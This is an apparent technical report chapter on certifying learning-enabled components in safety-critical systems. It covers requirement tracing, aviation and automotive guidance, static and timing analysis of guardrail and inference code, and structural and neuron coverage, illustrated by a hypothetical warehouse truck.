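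The operating domain is the hardest of these items to get right, because every later item depends on it. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) suggests a check that resembles reverse tracing. Every requirement on the component must refer to at least one parameter of the operating domain, and every parameter must appear in at least one requirement. If the truck's domain lists wet floors but no requirement mentions them, either the parameter is superfluous or a requirement is missing.

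*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA expects developers to define the domain but gives them no guidance on how. Werner and colleagues proposed a standard table format and tried it on a network that compresses the tables of a collision-avoidance system. The resulting domain was more detailed than others published for the same use, but detail alone does not show that a domain is complete.

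Agogino and colleagues treat data as instances of the requirements on the network's behaviour, so a missing kind of image has the same effect as a missing requirement, and a wrong label the same effect as a wrong requirement. Two of the data properties they define can conflict. A representative dataset has the same proportions as the operating environment, while a balanced one contains each class equally often. If the truck's camera records a person in one frame out of 200, a network trained on representative data could propose full speed every time and be right in 99.5 per cent of frames. Balanced data prevent this but exaggerate how often people appear. The data requirements therefore have to state which property applies to which dataset.

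### No weight answers to a requirement

N1 traces to model version 12 as a whole, not to any particular part of it. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) calls traceability objectives "irrelevant" here because, he says, neither the model's elements nor its lines of code represent design choices.

Reverse tracing therefore doesn't work for the network. A reviewer can find the service-mode line by reading the guardrail's code, but nobody can find a learned preference for high-visibility vests by reading the network's weights. Changing a network requirement also means more retesting. To change a constant in G4, the developers edit one value and repeat the tests linked to it. To extend N1 from 8 to 10 metres, they have to retrain the network, which can change every weight, so they must then repeat all its tests,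 including those for requirements that stayed the same.

Cofer's claim covers only the inside of the model, so links to data and test results can still be useful. He would accept different substitutes for the missing links inside the model depending on the criticality level. At DAL D, he proposes treating the software as a black box and testing it against its requirements, perhaps with a description of its operating domain, datasets and basic architecture. The missing links hardly matter at DAL D because that level requires very little about implementation and nothing about unintended functions.

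For higher levels, up to DAL A, Cofer would begin with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Their developers would have to show, through formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data, that the networks have no unintended behaviour. He excludes images from this approach, so it would not cover the truck's network, which reads camera images.

### Arguing from data and process

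According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of EASA's guidance, developers must set quality requirements for the data, check the data against them, and document each step from raw data to the delivered model. If they claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model, they must also qualify the training tools. Where they cannot fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, and the truck's guardrail could be one of them.

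A well-documented process can still produce a bad model, so developers also need to explain why the evidence supports the safety requirements. The University of York published a method for this in 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. Its six stages cover the component's scope and safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers make a claim, such as "these data requirements are sufficient for the safety requirements", and support it with evidence. The resulting argument connects a hazard to a test result without requiring engineers to explain what individual weights do, and it can form part of the system's safety case.

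### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, applied similar steps to the automotive specification for AI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), a paper for the British standards body BSI. The paper describes a self-driving car with a camera and a network that draws a box around each road sign and classifies it.

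The analysis starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss in 1,000 miles and converts this into a probability for each sign. The camera films each sign many times, so the engineers can then work out how many frames must contain a correct detection. The braking distance determines how early the detections must begin. Three safety requirements (SR) result:

- SR1: the network shall detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of frames when they are within 80 metres.
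- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the network shall report none with a probability above 99 per cent per frame. (Hawkins's wording is ambiguous, but this is the likely meaning.)
- SR3: the detected position shall be within 1.2 metres of the true position.

SR2 is less strict than it looks, because at 30 frames per second an error rate of 1 per cent produces a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car therefore needs conventional code that waits until the network has detected a sign in several frames, and SR2 needs a link to that code. Even this may not be enough, because a network that misclassifies an advertising board as a sign in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

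Hawkins next turns the safety requirements into two machine-learning requirements (MLRs). MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. MLR2 requires the same minimum score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for partly hidden or damaged signs.

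The step from SR1, SR2 and SR3 to MLR1 is the weakest in the example. In a combined score, good results on one measure can offset poor results on another, so two detectors that both score 0.90 may differ in how many signs they miss. Hawkins says engineers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but he outlines how to do so only for SR3, by converting errors in the image into metres.

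Five data requirements (DR) follow. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads and covers 43 classes of sign.

| Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| DR1: images are representative of the car's own camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The developers remove images of irrelevant German signs. |
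| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The people who label the images receive training, and reviewers check random samples. |
| DR4: each sign has an equal number of images | The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs. |
| DR5: images represent every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. |

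The six conditions in DR5 have four, four, four, three, three and three settings, which gives 1,728 combinations. One image of each sign class in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations, such as strong glare in dense fog, are not viable, but developers who took DR5 literally would still depend heavily on synthetic images.

The developers in the example train many candidate networks, log the reason for each choice, and select the network with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People not involved in development prepare the verification data. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze simulating fog reaches a strength of 0.5.

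The trace from this result back to MLR2 has two gaps. First, MLR2 covers fog up to "high", so somebody has to establish that "high" means no more than 0.5 on the haze scale. Second, Hawkins says verification should show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but none of the requirements above mentions a human driver. A test criterion without a requirement would count as a finding in a review of the guardrail, and it should count as one here too.

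### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA asks for measurements of the trained model itself. In a series of technical exchanges with industry, it described six engineering characteristics, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The truck examples below are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Difference between proposed speeds and the speeds in the labelled data |
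| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Speeds proposed in a lit aisle and during a power cut |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Average error in aisles that the training data do not include |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 95 per cent confidence that the average error is below 0.2 m/s |
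| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes | Change in proposed speed when a lamp flickers |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover all valid input values | Images for every light level and posture in the domain |

Precision differs from expected error, because a network that has memorised its training images can have excellent precision on them and a large error in a new aisle. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on the six characteristics and to show that the deployed system meets them. Applicants can do this without tracing requirements to individual weights, and engineers can repeat the measurements after retraining.

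The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than Cofer's slides do. If the truck's network proposes full speed towards a visitor in a grey coat, and grey coats belong to the operating domain, the FAA's definition treats the output as intended behaviour with a large error. Cofer also looks for unintended behaviour inside the domain, on inputs that lie between the training examples. Under the FAA's definition, only the other measurements can reveal the failure, and an average error can easily hide it if grey coats are rare.

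### The Overarching Properties

Another approach, called Overarching Properties, replaces the detailed objectives of the standards with three properties that a product must have. The FAA and NASA are considering it as an alternative basis for approving unconventional software.

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
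- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent is close to validation, and Correctness is close to verification. Innocuity covers the kind of problem that reverse tracing finds in conventional code, such as the truck's service-mode line.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical aircraft. The FAA published the report, but it is not FAA policy. Three cameras supply three networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading relative to the runway's centre line after touchdown. The flight management system uses the estimates to steer. The researchers assume DAL A because a failure could be catastrophic.

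Their chain starts as it would for conventional software, with a system requirement to provide the angle between the aircraft and the runway and a high-level requirement that the network calculate it. The next level would normally describe the code in detail, but here it is a derived requirement on the training data. The data must include artificially altered images that cover all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output.

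Because reverse tracing fails for a network, engineers must argue Innocuity another way. Paul and colleagues ask them to list every way the network could contribute to harm and, for each one, to write a requirement on the network component or on the system that receives its output. In the example, the flight management system must announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If all three networks have the same weights, however, they may produce the same wrong answer, which this check will not detect.

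The argument depends on the list of failures being complete, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to prove for a real-world system. Their results also show how little a data requirement can guarantee, because counting the training images would not have revealed the network's weakness at night. The network they chose had learned from about 179,000 simulated images, almost equally divided between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Night had slightly more images than any other condition, yet the network's squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other three.

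### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins Aerospace has taken its altitude-advice network through part of the FAA's process. The compact network performs a function called Recommended Cruise Level, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because it had little potential for harm, and its purely advisory role kept it at DAL D. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins.

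Collins submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating domain. It explained how the company collected and prepared the training data and trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also reported test results against the requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function. This evidence closely matches the black-box proposal in Cofer's slides, which place an "optimal flight level" function among the simple, less critical uses of machine learning.

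The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, a way for this evidence to satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment, but it does not approve a finished product for use in aircraft.

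The case is a limited precedent for the truck because, at DAL D, nobody had to explain the network's internal structure. Engineers can also use the older algorithm to calculate what the network should recommend for a given flight, whereas no algorithm gives the correct speed for a warehouse image.

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would allow it in 2025 to certify a system that assists a human operator (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. As of October 2026, there is no easily found public record of such an approval, or of a later FAA agreement like the one with Collins. Either may exist, since companies and authorities do not always publish the details of certification projects.

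## Static analysis and timing of the guardrail and the inference code

A line of code that traces to a requirement can still fail when it runs. Static analysis looks for such failures without running the code. The simplest tools check the code against a list of rules, while the most powerful can prove that certain errors cannot occur, whatever the input. Engineers can apply all these methods to the truck's guardrail and, with more difficulty, to the inference code. Both programs must also finish on time, because even a correct speed limit cannot prevent a collision if it reaches the motor too late.

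### Coding rules and MISRA C

C is the most widely used language for embedded systems. It gives programmers direct access to the hardware and adds no run-time checks, so a program that writes past the end of an array may carry on with corrupted memory. The C standard also leaves some operations undefined, which means it sets no requirements for what happens next. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) gives the example of shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places. A programmer would expect the result to be zero, but many Intel processors use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so they shift by zero places and leave the number unchanged.

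Safety standards therefore require or recommend using only a subset of the language. The best-known subset of C is MISRA C, which the British motor industry first published in 1998 and other industries soon adopted. Bagnara and colleagues describe the 2012 edition, and revised editions followed in 2023 and 2025. MISRA C bans the most important undefined operations and limits features that programmers easily misuse. Developers must follow its "mandatory" guidelines, but they may depart from a "required" guideline if they record and justify the deviation, and from an "advisory" one with less paperwork.

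A static analysis tool can always determine whether code breaks a guideline about the names or types of variables. Other guidelines depend on values that exist only while the program runs, and no tool can always determine whether code follows them. When a tool cannot tell, it can either report a violation that may not exist or report nothing and risk missing a real one.

### Data flow and control flow

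Data-flow analysis tracks where a program sets and uses each variable. Suppose the guardrail sets the commanded speed when the range sensor is working and when it has failed, but not while the sensor is starting up. During start-up, the guardrail would send the motor whatever value happened to be in memory. Data-flow analysis examines every path, so it would find this error even if no test covered the start-up phase.

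Control-flow analysis examines the order in which instructions can run. It finds code that can never run, such as a brake command placed after a return statement, and loops that may never end. It also finds recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through others, and may use up the memory reserved for function calls. Engineers can combine the two analyses to check that the network's output reaches the motor only through the guardrail. Pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, make this check harder. If the analyser cannot determine where a pointer leads, it must assume that a write through that pointer could change almost anything in memory.

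### A guardrail that fails to brake

Neither method calculates with the variables' values, so neither would necessarily find a dangerous defect in this version of the truck's speed check:

```c
v_max = -a*t + sqrtf(a*a*t*t + 2.0f*a*(d - m));
if (v > v_max) brake();
```

The first line is the braking formula with t = 0.4 s, a = 3 m/s² and m = 0.5 m. Abstract interpretation, the strongest of the common methods, can find the defect. Instead of calculating with single values, it calculates with sets that contain every possible value, in the simplest case ranges. If the sensor reports distances from 0 to 30 metres, the analyser obtains:

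| Expression | Range |
|---|---|
| d | 0 to 30 |
| d − m | −0.5 to 29.5 |
| 2a(d − m) | −3 to 177 |
| a²t² + 2a(d − m) | −1.56 to 178.44 |

The last range includes negative numbers, so the analyser raises an alarm at the square root. The argument is negative whenever d is below 0.26 metres. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the square root of a negative number is NaN ("not a number"), so v_max is also NaN. Any greater-than, less-than or equality comparison with NaN is false. The condition `v > v_max` is therefore false, and the truck does not brake.

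This could happen when someone walks up to the stationary truck and stands 20 centimetres in front of it. If the network then proposes 0.5 metres per second, the guardrail lets the truck drive into the person. Tests at 6 metres would not reveal the defect, even if they made the condition true in one case and false in another.

A second problem is that v_max is negative between 0.26 and 0.5 metres. The line of code traced in the previous section caps the commanded speed at v_max, so it would send a negative speed and the truck might reverse into somebody behind it. Braking whenever d ≤ m removes both problems, because the formula then runs only for distances above 0.5 metres. At those distances, the argument of the square root lies between 1.44 and 178.44, and v_max lies between 0 and about 12.16, apart from tiny rounding errors.

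### Why the negated comparison is safer

The engineers can add a second defence by rewriting the condition as `!(v <= v_max)`. The result is the same for ordinary numbers, but if either value is NaN, the comparison is false, its negation is true, and the truck brakes.

| Situation | `v > v_max` | `!(v <= v_max)` |
|---|---|---|
| v = 4.5, v_max = 4.67 | accepts | accepts |
| v = 5, v_max = 4.67 | brakes | brakes |
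| v = 0.5, v_max is NaN | accepts | brakes |
| v is NaN, v_max = 4.67 | accepts | brakes |

In the last row, the network itself has produced NaN, possibly because of an overflow. SonarSource, which makes a code checker, reproduces an example from the MISRA C++ guidelines in which a program multiplies 10³⁸ by 10 and then by 0.1. In single precision, the first product is too large to store and becomes infinity, and multiplying by 0.1 leaves it infinite. If a later layer subtracts one infinity from another, the result is NaN. The original condition would pass the NaN to the motor controller. If the controller converts it to a whole number of millimetres per second, the C standard does not define the result.

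The negated test still accepts a speed of minus infinity. If the sensor's driver reports infinity when there is no echo, v_max is also infinite and every finite speed passes. The code should therefore check that its inputs are finite and within their physical range. Many compilers also have a "fast math" option that assumes NaN never occurs. With this option on, the compiler may turn the negated test back into the original one. The engineers must switch it off for the guardrail and add a comment so that nobody later simplifies the condition.

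MISRA C has had a directive against undetected infinities and NaNs since an amendment to its 2012 edition, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 D4.15*. A tool that checks this directive may still miss the truck's comparison. The checker described in MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.15* reports a computed value if the code passes it untested to another function, but not if the code uses it in a comparison, as the guardrail does with v_max. It works only with an option that disables several other checks. A separate check on the square root's argument might catch the defect, but the engineers have to know which checks are active before they can rely on a clean report.

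### False alarms and soundness

An analyser is sound for a class of errors if it never misses an error of that class. To achieve this, it considers every value that might occur, and sometimes includes values that cannot occur. Suppose another part of the guardrail reserves half the measured distance and computes the remainder as d − 0.5d. For distances from 0 to 30 metres, the true remainder lies between 0 and 15. An analyser that stores only the range of each expression subtracts the range 0 to 15 from the range 0 to 30 and gets −15 to 30. If the next line takes the square root of the remainder, the analyser falsely warns that the input could be negative. A more precise analyser records that both terms depend on the same d, but needs more time and memory.

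A sound analyser that raises no alarm has proved the program free of the errors it covers. Kastner (2017) reports using one successfully on concurrent car software, in which one task may change a variable while another reads it. The proof depends on the assumptions that engineers give the analyser. If they enter a distance range of 0.5 to 30 metres because the truck normally stops half a metre from an obstacle, the analyser will no longer report the truck's defect, even though it is still in the code. A proof based on 0 to 30 metres would also be invalid if the sensor driver returned −1 after a fault.

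Static analysis of a large program can produce more findings than anyone can review. *Taming the Violation Tsunami* (2026), a slide deck from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux for safety-related systems, gives the results of running the commercial tool Coverity on a standard Linux configuration. In 51 minutes, Coverity reported 344,983 defects and rule violations in about 2.35 million lines, or roughly one for every seven lines. According to ELISA, most of them are not problems. Many may be genuine but harmless violations rather than false alarms, but someone still has to tell them apart from the dangerous ones. The truck's guardrail is small enough for engineers to investigate every finding, which is a good reason to keep it small.

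### Inference code that suits analysis

Code for a plain neural network can be simple to analyse. A layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs needs only a few lines:

```c
for (i = 0; i < 32; i++) {
    acc = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 64; j++)
        acc += w[i][j] * x[j];
    y[i] = (acc > 0.0f) ? acc : 0.0f;
}
```

Both loops have fixed limits and every array has a fixed size, so an analyser can easily prove that no index falls outside its array. It can also bound the sums, which engineers can use to rule out overflow. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the magnitude of `acc` cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the bias and the 64 weights, apart from rounding. A later section describes how to carry such ranges through the whole network to prove properties of its output.

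The layer's last line can conceal an error. Suppose a covered camera produces a completely black image, and the preprocessing code divides zero by zero when it adjusts the contrast. Every input is then NaN, and so is every sum. The comparison `acc > 0.0f` is false, so the layer outputs zeros, and the remaining layers compute a plausible speed that is unrelated to the aisle. Checking that speed for NaN would not reveal the error. *Floating Point (FLP)*, part of a coding standard from the Software Engineering Institute, recommends checking floating-point inputs for exceptional values. The truck's code should do this before the first layer.

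General machine-learning frameworks are much harder to analyse because they have to run many different networks. They typically read the network's structure from a file, allocate memory while running and select functions through pointers, so the source code lacks much of the information an analyser needs. Developers can cut a general framework down. *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL D* (2021) describes how the software company Apex.AI did this with ROS 2, a popular robotics framework, by reducing its features, fixing its memory in advance and removing recursion and calls that could wait indefinitely. This is the company's own account, and ROS 2 passes messages between programs rather than running neural networks, but the same changes would make inference code easier to analyse.

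Another solution is to keep the complicated software out of the safety-critical part. Slides published by Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, describe a driverless vehicle whose software is divided much like the warehouse truck's. A low-level safety layer in C prevents collisions through an emergency stop and follows ISO 26262, while larger C++ software handles navigation. The developers also analysed the C++ software, but the tool first had to translate it into C and write out operations that C++ performs implicitly.

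### Apollo and later studies

Tabani and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, measured how well Apollo, Baidu's complete open driving system, followed the standard's software guidelines on design, implementation and testing. They pointed out that much driving software comes from the mainstream market and was never meant for cars. According to a later summary in *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026), they found significant gaps, especially in modules that depend on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors (GPUs). These findings describe Apollo as it was in 2019.

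Researchers responded partly by separating the software. In *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues moved Apollo's control component from Linux to a small real-time operating system designed for cars and used a hypervisor to isolate it from the rest of the software. This makes the control code easier to assess but leaves the perception code unchanged.

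Camara and colleagues studied research code, an earlier stage of development from which companies often build products. They ran static analysis tools on 178 published programs for detecting objects around a car. Only 13 (7.3 per cent) had no critical errors and no severe security problems. Sixty-nine of the 178 contained code that caught an error and silently ignored it, so a failed laser-scanner reading could go unnoticed while the program reported normal operation. A program's popularity on GitHub was unrelated to its number of errors.

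The figure of 7.3 per cent may be too harsh, because the critical errors include failed imports, which Pylint also reports when a library is missing from the computer that runs the analysis. It may also be too lenient, because a program without such errors is still far from meeting ISO 26262. The programs are written in Python, which developers would normally replace before running a network on a small embedded processor, so the study is better evidence about the code developers start from than about the code they install.

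### Analysing GPU code

A GPU runs the same function, called a kernel, in thousands of threads at once. This speeds up a neural network but introduces errors that ordinary C analysis does not cover. In a data race, for example, two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The result may differ from run to run on the same input.

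In *Brook Auto* (2018), Trompouki and Kosmidis concluded that the usual GPU programming models could not meet ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, partly because a memory error in a kernel often crashes the driver software and forces a restart of the whole system. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023) sets out rules for CUDA, the company's language for its GPUs, and these rules are meant to be used with a standard such as MISRA's. One rule concerns kernels that start successfully but then fail, because the error may be reported only by a later call. If the truck's inference code doesn't check for such errors, it may read an old speed from memory and treat it as new.

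Proof tools for GPU code have also improved. *Provable GPU Data-Races in Static Race Detection* (Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange, 2022) extends a tool that can prove a kernel free of data races. For a certain class of kernels, the method also ensures that every alarm is a real race. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses AI agents to establish memory and thread safety for existing CUDA code. The guarantees apply only to the CUDA features the system supports and under stated conditions on the kernel's inputs. The system does not prove that the kernel's results are correct. These advances weaken the 2018 objection, but developers still have to cover the driver and the vendor's libraries, whose source code they often cannot see.

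### Bounding the execution time

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a given processor, for any permitted input and any starting state of the hardware. On the truck, the guardrail's execution time is part of the reaction time t in the braking formula. If the guardrail takes longer than the engineers assumed, v_max is too high.

Static timing analysis usually starts from the compiled program, because the compiler may have rearranged the source code. The analyser divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run in sequence and works out which block can follow which. It then finds the largest number of times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to calculate a maximum time c for each block. The bound is the largest possible value of

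T = Σ c_b · n_b

where n_b is the number of times block b runs on a path that the program can take. Suppose the guardrail searches 180 distance readings for the shortest, at up to 12 processor cycles per reading, and needs 100 cycles for the formula. It then either brakes, which takes 60 cycles, or accepts the proposal, which takes 20. The bound is 180·12 + 100 + 60 = 2,320 cycles, or 23.2 microseconds on a processor running at 100 megahertz.

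Car makers often measure instead. They run the software under stressful conditions, record the longest time and check that it stays within the planned time limit. This is easier on complicated hardware, but the longest measured time is only a lower limit on the true worst case, as with the pendulum's network. Some tools combine the methods by measuring short blocks of code on the real processor and calculating the longest path through them. The result is still uncertain if the measurements missed a block's slowest run.

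The inference code for a plain network is well suited to timing analysis because it follows almost the same path for every input. The layer above always performs 2,048 multiplications, whatever the camera shows. Only the comparison in its last line has two outcomes, and the analyser can assume the slower one. Object detection is less regular because the code after the network often has to sort and merge the detections. Code that does this takes longest in a crowded aisle, so its developers have to limit the number of detections it processes.

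### Caches, multicore chips and accelerators

A fixed sequence of instructions can still take different amounts of time to run. Most larger processors have a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose reading a weight takes 4 cycles if it is in the cache and 100 if it is not, and each transfer from main memory brings in 16 neighbouring weights. If the layer reads its 2,048 weights in order, one read in 16 is slow, and the reads take 20,480 cycles in total. An analyser that cannot predict the cache's contents must assume that every read is slow, which gives a bound of 204,800 cycles. This bound is safe, but the engineers may have to buy a processor far faster than they need to meet it.

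Running time is even harder to predict on a multicore chip. Even with a core to itself, the guardrail may have to wait while the network's core reads weights over the same memory connection. Bagnara and colleagues note that C programmers can roughly estimate running times on simple processors but cannot do so on current multicore designs without tools. Engineers can reduce the interference by reserving part of the cache for the guardrail, limiting the memory traffic of the other cores, or placing the guardrail's code and data in memory that only its own core uses.

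Unusual values can also affect timing. SEI warns that most processors stall for a significant time when an operation produces NaN. The effect depends on the processor, so engineers should include inputs that produce such values in their timing tests.

Manufacturers of GPUs and other accelerators often do not publish enough detail to build a timing model, and even measuring can be difficult. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues tried to measure the time and memory that Apollo's perception module used. The module made no progress in 24 hours when started under NVIDIA's standard profiling tool, so they had to switch off profiling at the start and select the relevant parts of the code by hand. These parts were hard to find because Apollo started its GPU kernels through many layers of function calls in a modified neural-network framework. The team eventually obtained detailed execution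 times, but these were measurements, not guaranteed bounds.

Developers can make GPU timing more predictable by choosing how the GPU accesses data. In a set of slides, Rodriguez (2026) compares three CUDA methods: the program copies data to the GPU explicitly, the driver moves data automatically when needed, or the GPU reads data directly from the main processor's memory. He rates direct reading as the most predictable and suitable for safety because the data doesn't have to be moved. These ratings are general judgements, and direct reading may be too slow for some networks.

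The truck can be safe without a strict bound on its network's execution time, because the watchdog catches late proposals. The guardrail, watchdog and fallback do need strict bounds, which is a strong reason to run all three on a simple processor. The network's timing mainly determines how often the truck stops unnecessarily.

### Clean code and a badly trained network

Suppose someone labels the training data in kilometres per hour while the rest of the truck's software uses metres per second. Where the correct speed is 1.8 m/s, the network would output about 6.5, which the software would read as metres per second. The inference code's loops, arrays and execution time would be unchanged, so analysing the code would not reveal the error. The guardrail would reduce the speed, but the truck would constantly drive at the limit.

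The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that static and dynamic code analysis may not be sufficient for machine-learning components, and that methods such as uncertainty estimation and operational monitoring need to become more important. Agogino and colleagues ask for separate evidence that the trained model and its executable version perform as required. Static analysis can contribute evidence about the executable by ruling out memory errors and overflows, but it provides almost no evidence that the trained model performs as required.

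## What structural coverage shows for the guardrail and for the network

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised, which static analysis cannot show. A coverage tool adds counters to a copy of the program, runs the tests and lists the parts whose counters are still at zero.

No test sets the flag for the truck's leftover service-mode line, so the coverage tool would report the line as unexecuted without anyone having to trace it to a requirement. Adding a test that sets the flag would raise coverage to 100 per cent but would not explain why the line is there.

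### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the guardrail makes its braking decision in one line:

```c
if (sensor_invalid || data_stale || v > v_max) brake();
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and here one test that makes the truck brake brings it to 100 per cent. Branch coverage requires each decision to be both true and false during testing, so the engineers need another test in which the truck does not brake. Both tests could use fresh data from a working sensor, in which case they would still pass if a programming mistake left `data_stale` permanently false, and the truck would drive using outdated distance readings.

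Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would expose this mistake. A condition is a single true-or-false element of a decision, and the braking decision has three. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough, all at a measured distance of 6 metres, where v_max is 4.67 m/s:

| Test | Sensor invalid | Data stale | v > v_max | Expected result |
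|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false (v = 4.5 m/s) | accept |
| 2 | true | false | false (v = 4.5 m/s) | brake |
| 3 | false | true | false (v = 4.5 m/s) | brake |
| 4 | false | false | true (v = 5 m/s) | brake |

Each braking test differs from test 1 in only one condition. A single test with all three conditions true would also make the truck brake, but it would not show which condition was responsible. Testing every combination would take eight tests. For a similar decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024 tests, compared with 11 for MC/DC.

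DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds branch coverage (which it calls decision coverage) at level B, and adds MC/DC at level A. A guardrail that must prevent a catastrophic failure would therefore need MC/DC.

All four tests pass even if the guardrail still has the not-a-number defect, which lets the truck drive towards a person 20 centimetres away. The defect makes `v > v_max` false, an outcome test 1 already covers. Coverage tools measure only existing code, so they cannot reveal that the program lacks a check for very short distances. Once the engineers add `d <= m` as a fourth condition, MC/DC requires a test in which that condition alone triggers the brake.

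High coverage is weak evidence that a program has few faults. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found no correlation between conventional code coverage and defect detection. Coverage is more useful for revealing gaps in testing, and the guardrail is small enough that engineers can explain every gap.

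### Why one image covers the inference code

The layer of inference code in the previous section has 32 neurons, each of which computes one output. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it outputs zero. One camera image runs both of the layer's loops to the end and usually activates some neurons but not others, so the code takes the activation branch both ways. When it does, that one image achieves 100 per cent statement, branch and MC/DC coverage of the layer.

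*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) measured this effect on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for every network, and one was enough for most of them. The count covered only lines of Python, not the compiled framework underneath.

Coverage is still useful for the code around the network. The truck's preprocessing may contain a branch for a completely black image, and the code that merges detections may contain one for a crowded aisle. Engineers need to know if no test has reached those branches, and coverage measurement shows this.

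An activation pattern, the list of neurons that are active for a given input, is the network's closest equivalent to a path through a program. The whole network behaves as one linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern, and the formula changes when the pattern does. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, though some may be impossible to reach. For the layer of 32 neurons, the maximum is about 4.3 billion, and testing each pattern once would take about 50 days at 1,000 tests per second. A second layer of the same size would raise the maximum to 2⁶⁴, and the tests would take more than 500 million years. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compares covering every pattern to testing every path through a program and rejects it as computationally intractable.

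### Neuron coverage

Researchers have therefore looked for measures that are harder to satisfy than code coverage but don't require a test for every pattern. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. (The formula printed in their paper requires every input to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one is enough.) If one image activates 14 of the truck's 32 neurons and another activates six more, neuron coverage at a threshold of zero is 20/32, or 62.5 per cent. In the experiment with ten random inputs, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3 to 33.1 per cent.

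Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold, and nobody has a clear rule for choosing it. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran unmodified test images through eight networks and found average coverage of 85.6 per cent at a threshold of zero and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their tool, DeepXplore, starts from an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree. It then changes the input in small steps, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. In one case, darkening a road image slightly made a steering network turn right instead of left, towards the crash barrier. Starting from 2,000 inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements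 for each network.

The search for disagreement accounts for most of these results. In three trials on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the tool with and without the neuron-coverage goal. Adding the goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. The researchers considered the trade-off worthwhile because the generated images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its original, which also increases when an image is only more distorted.

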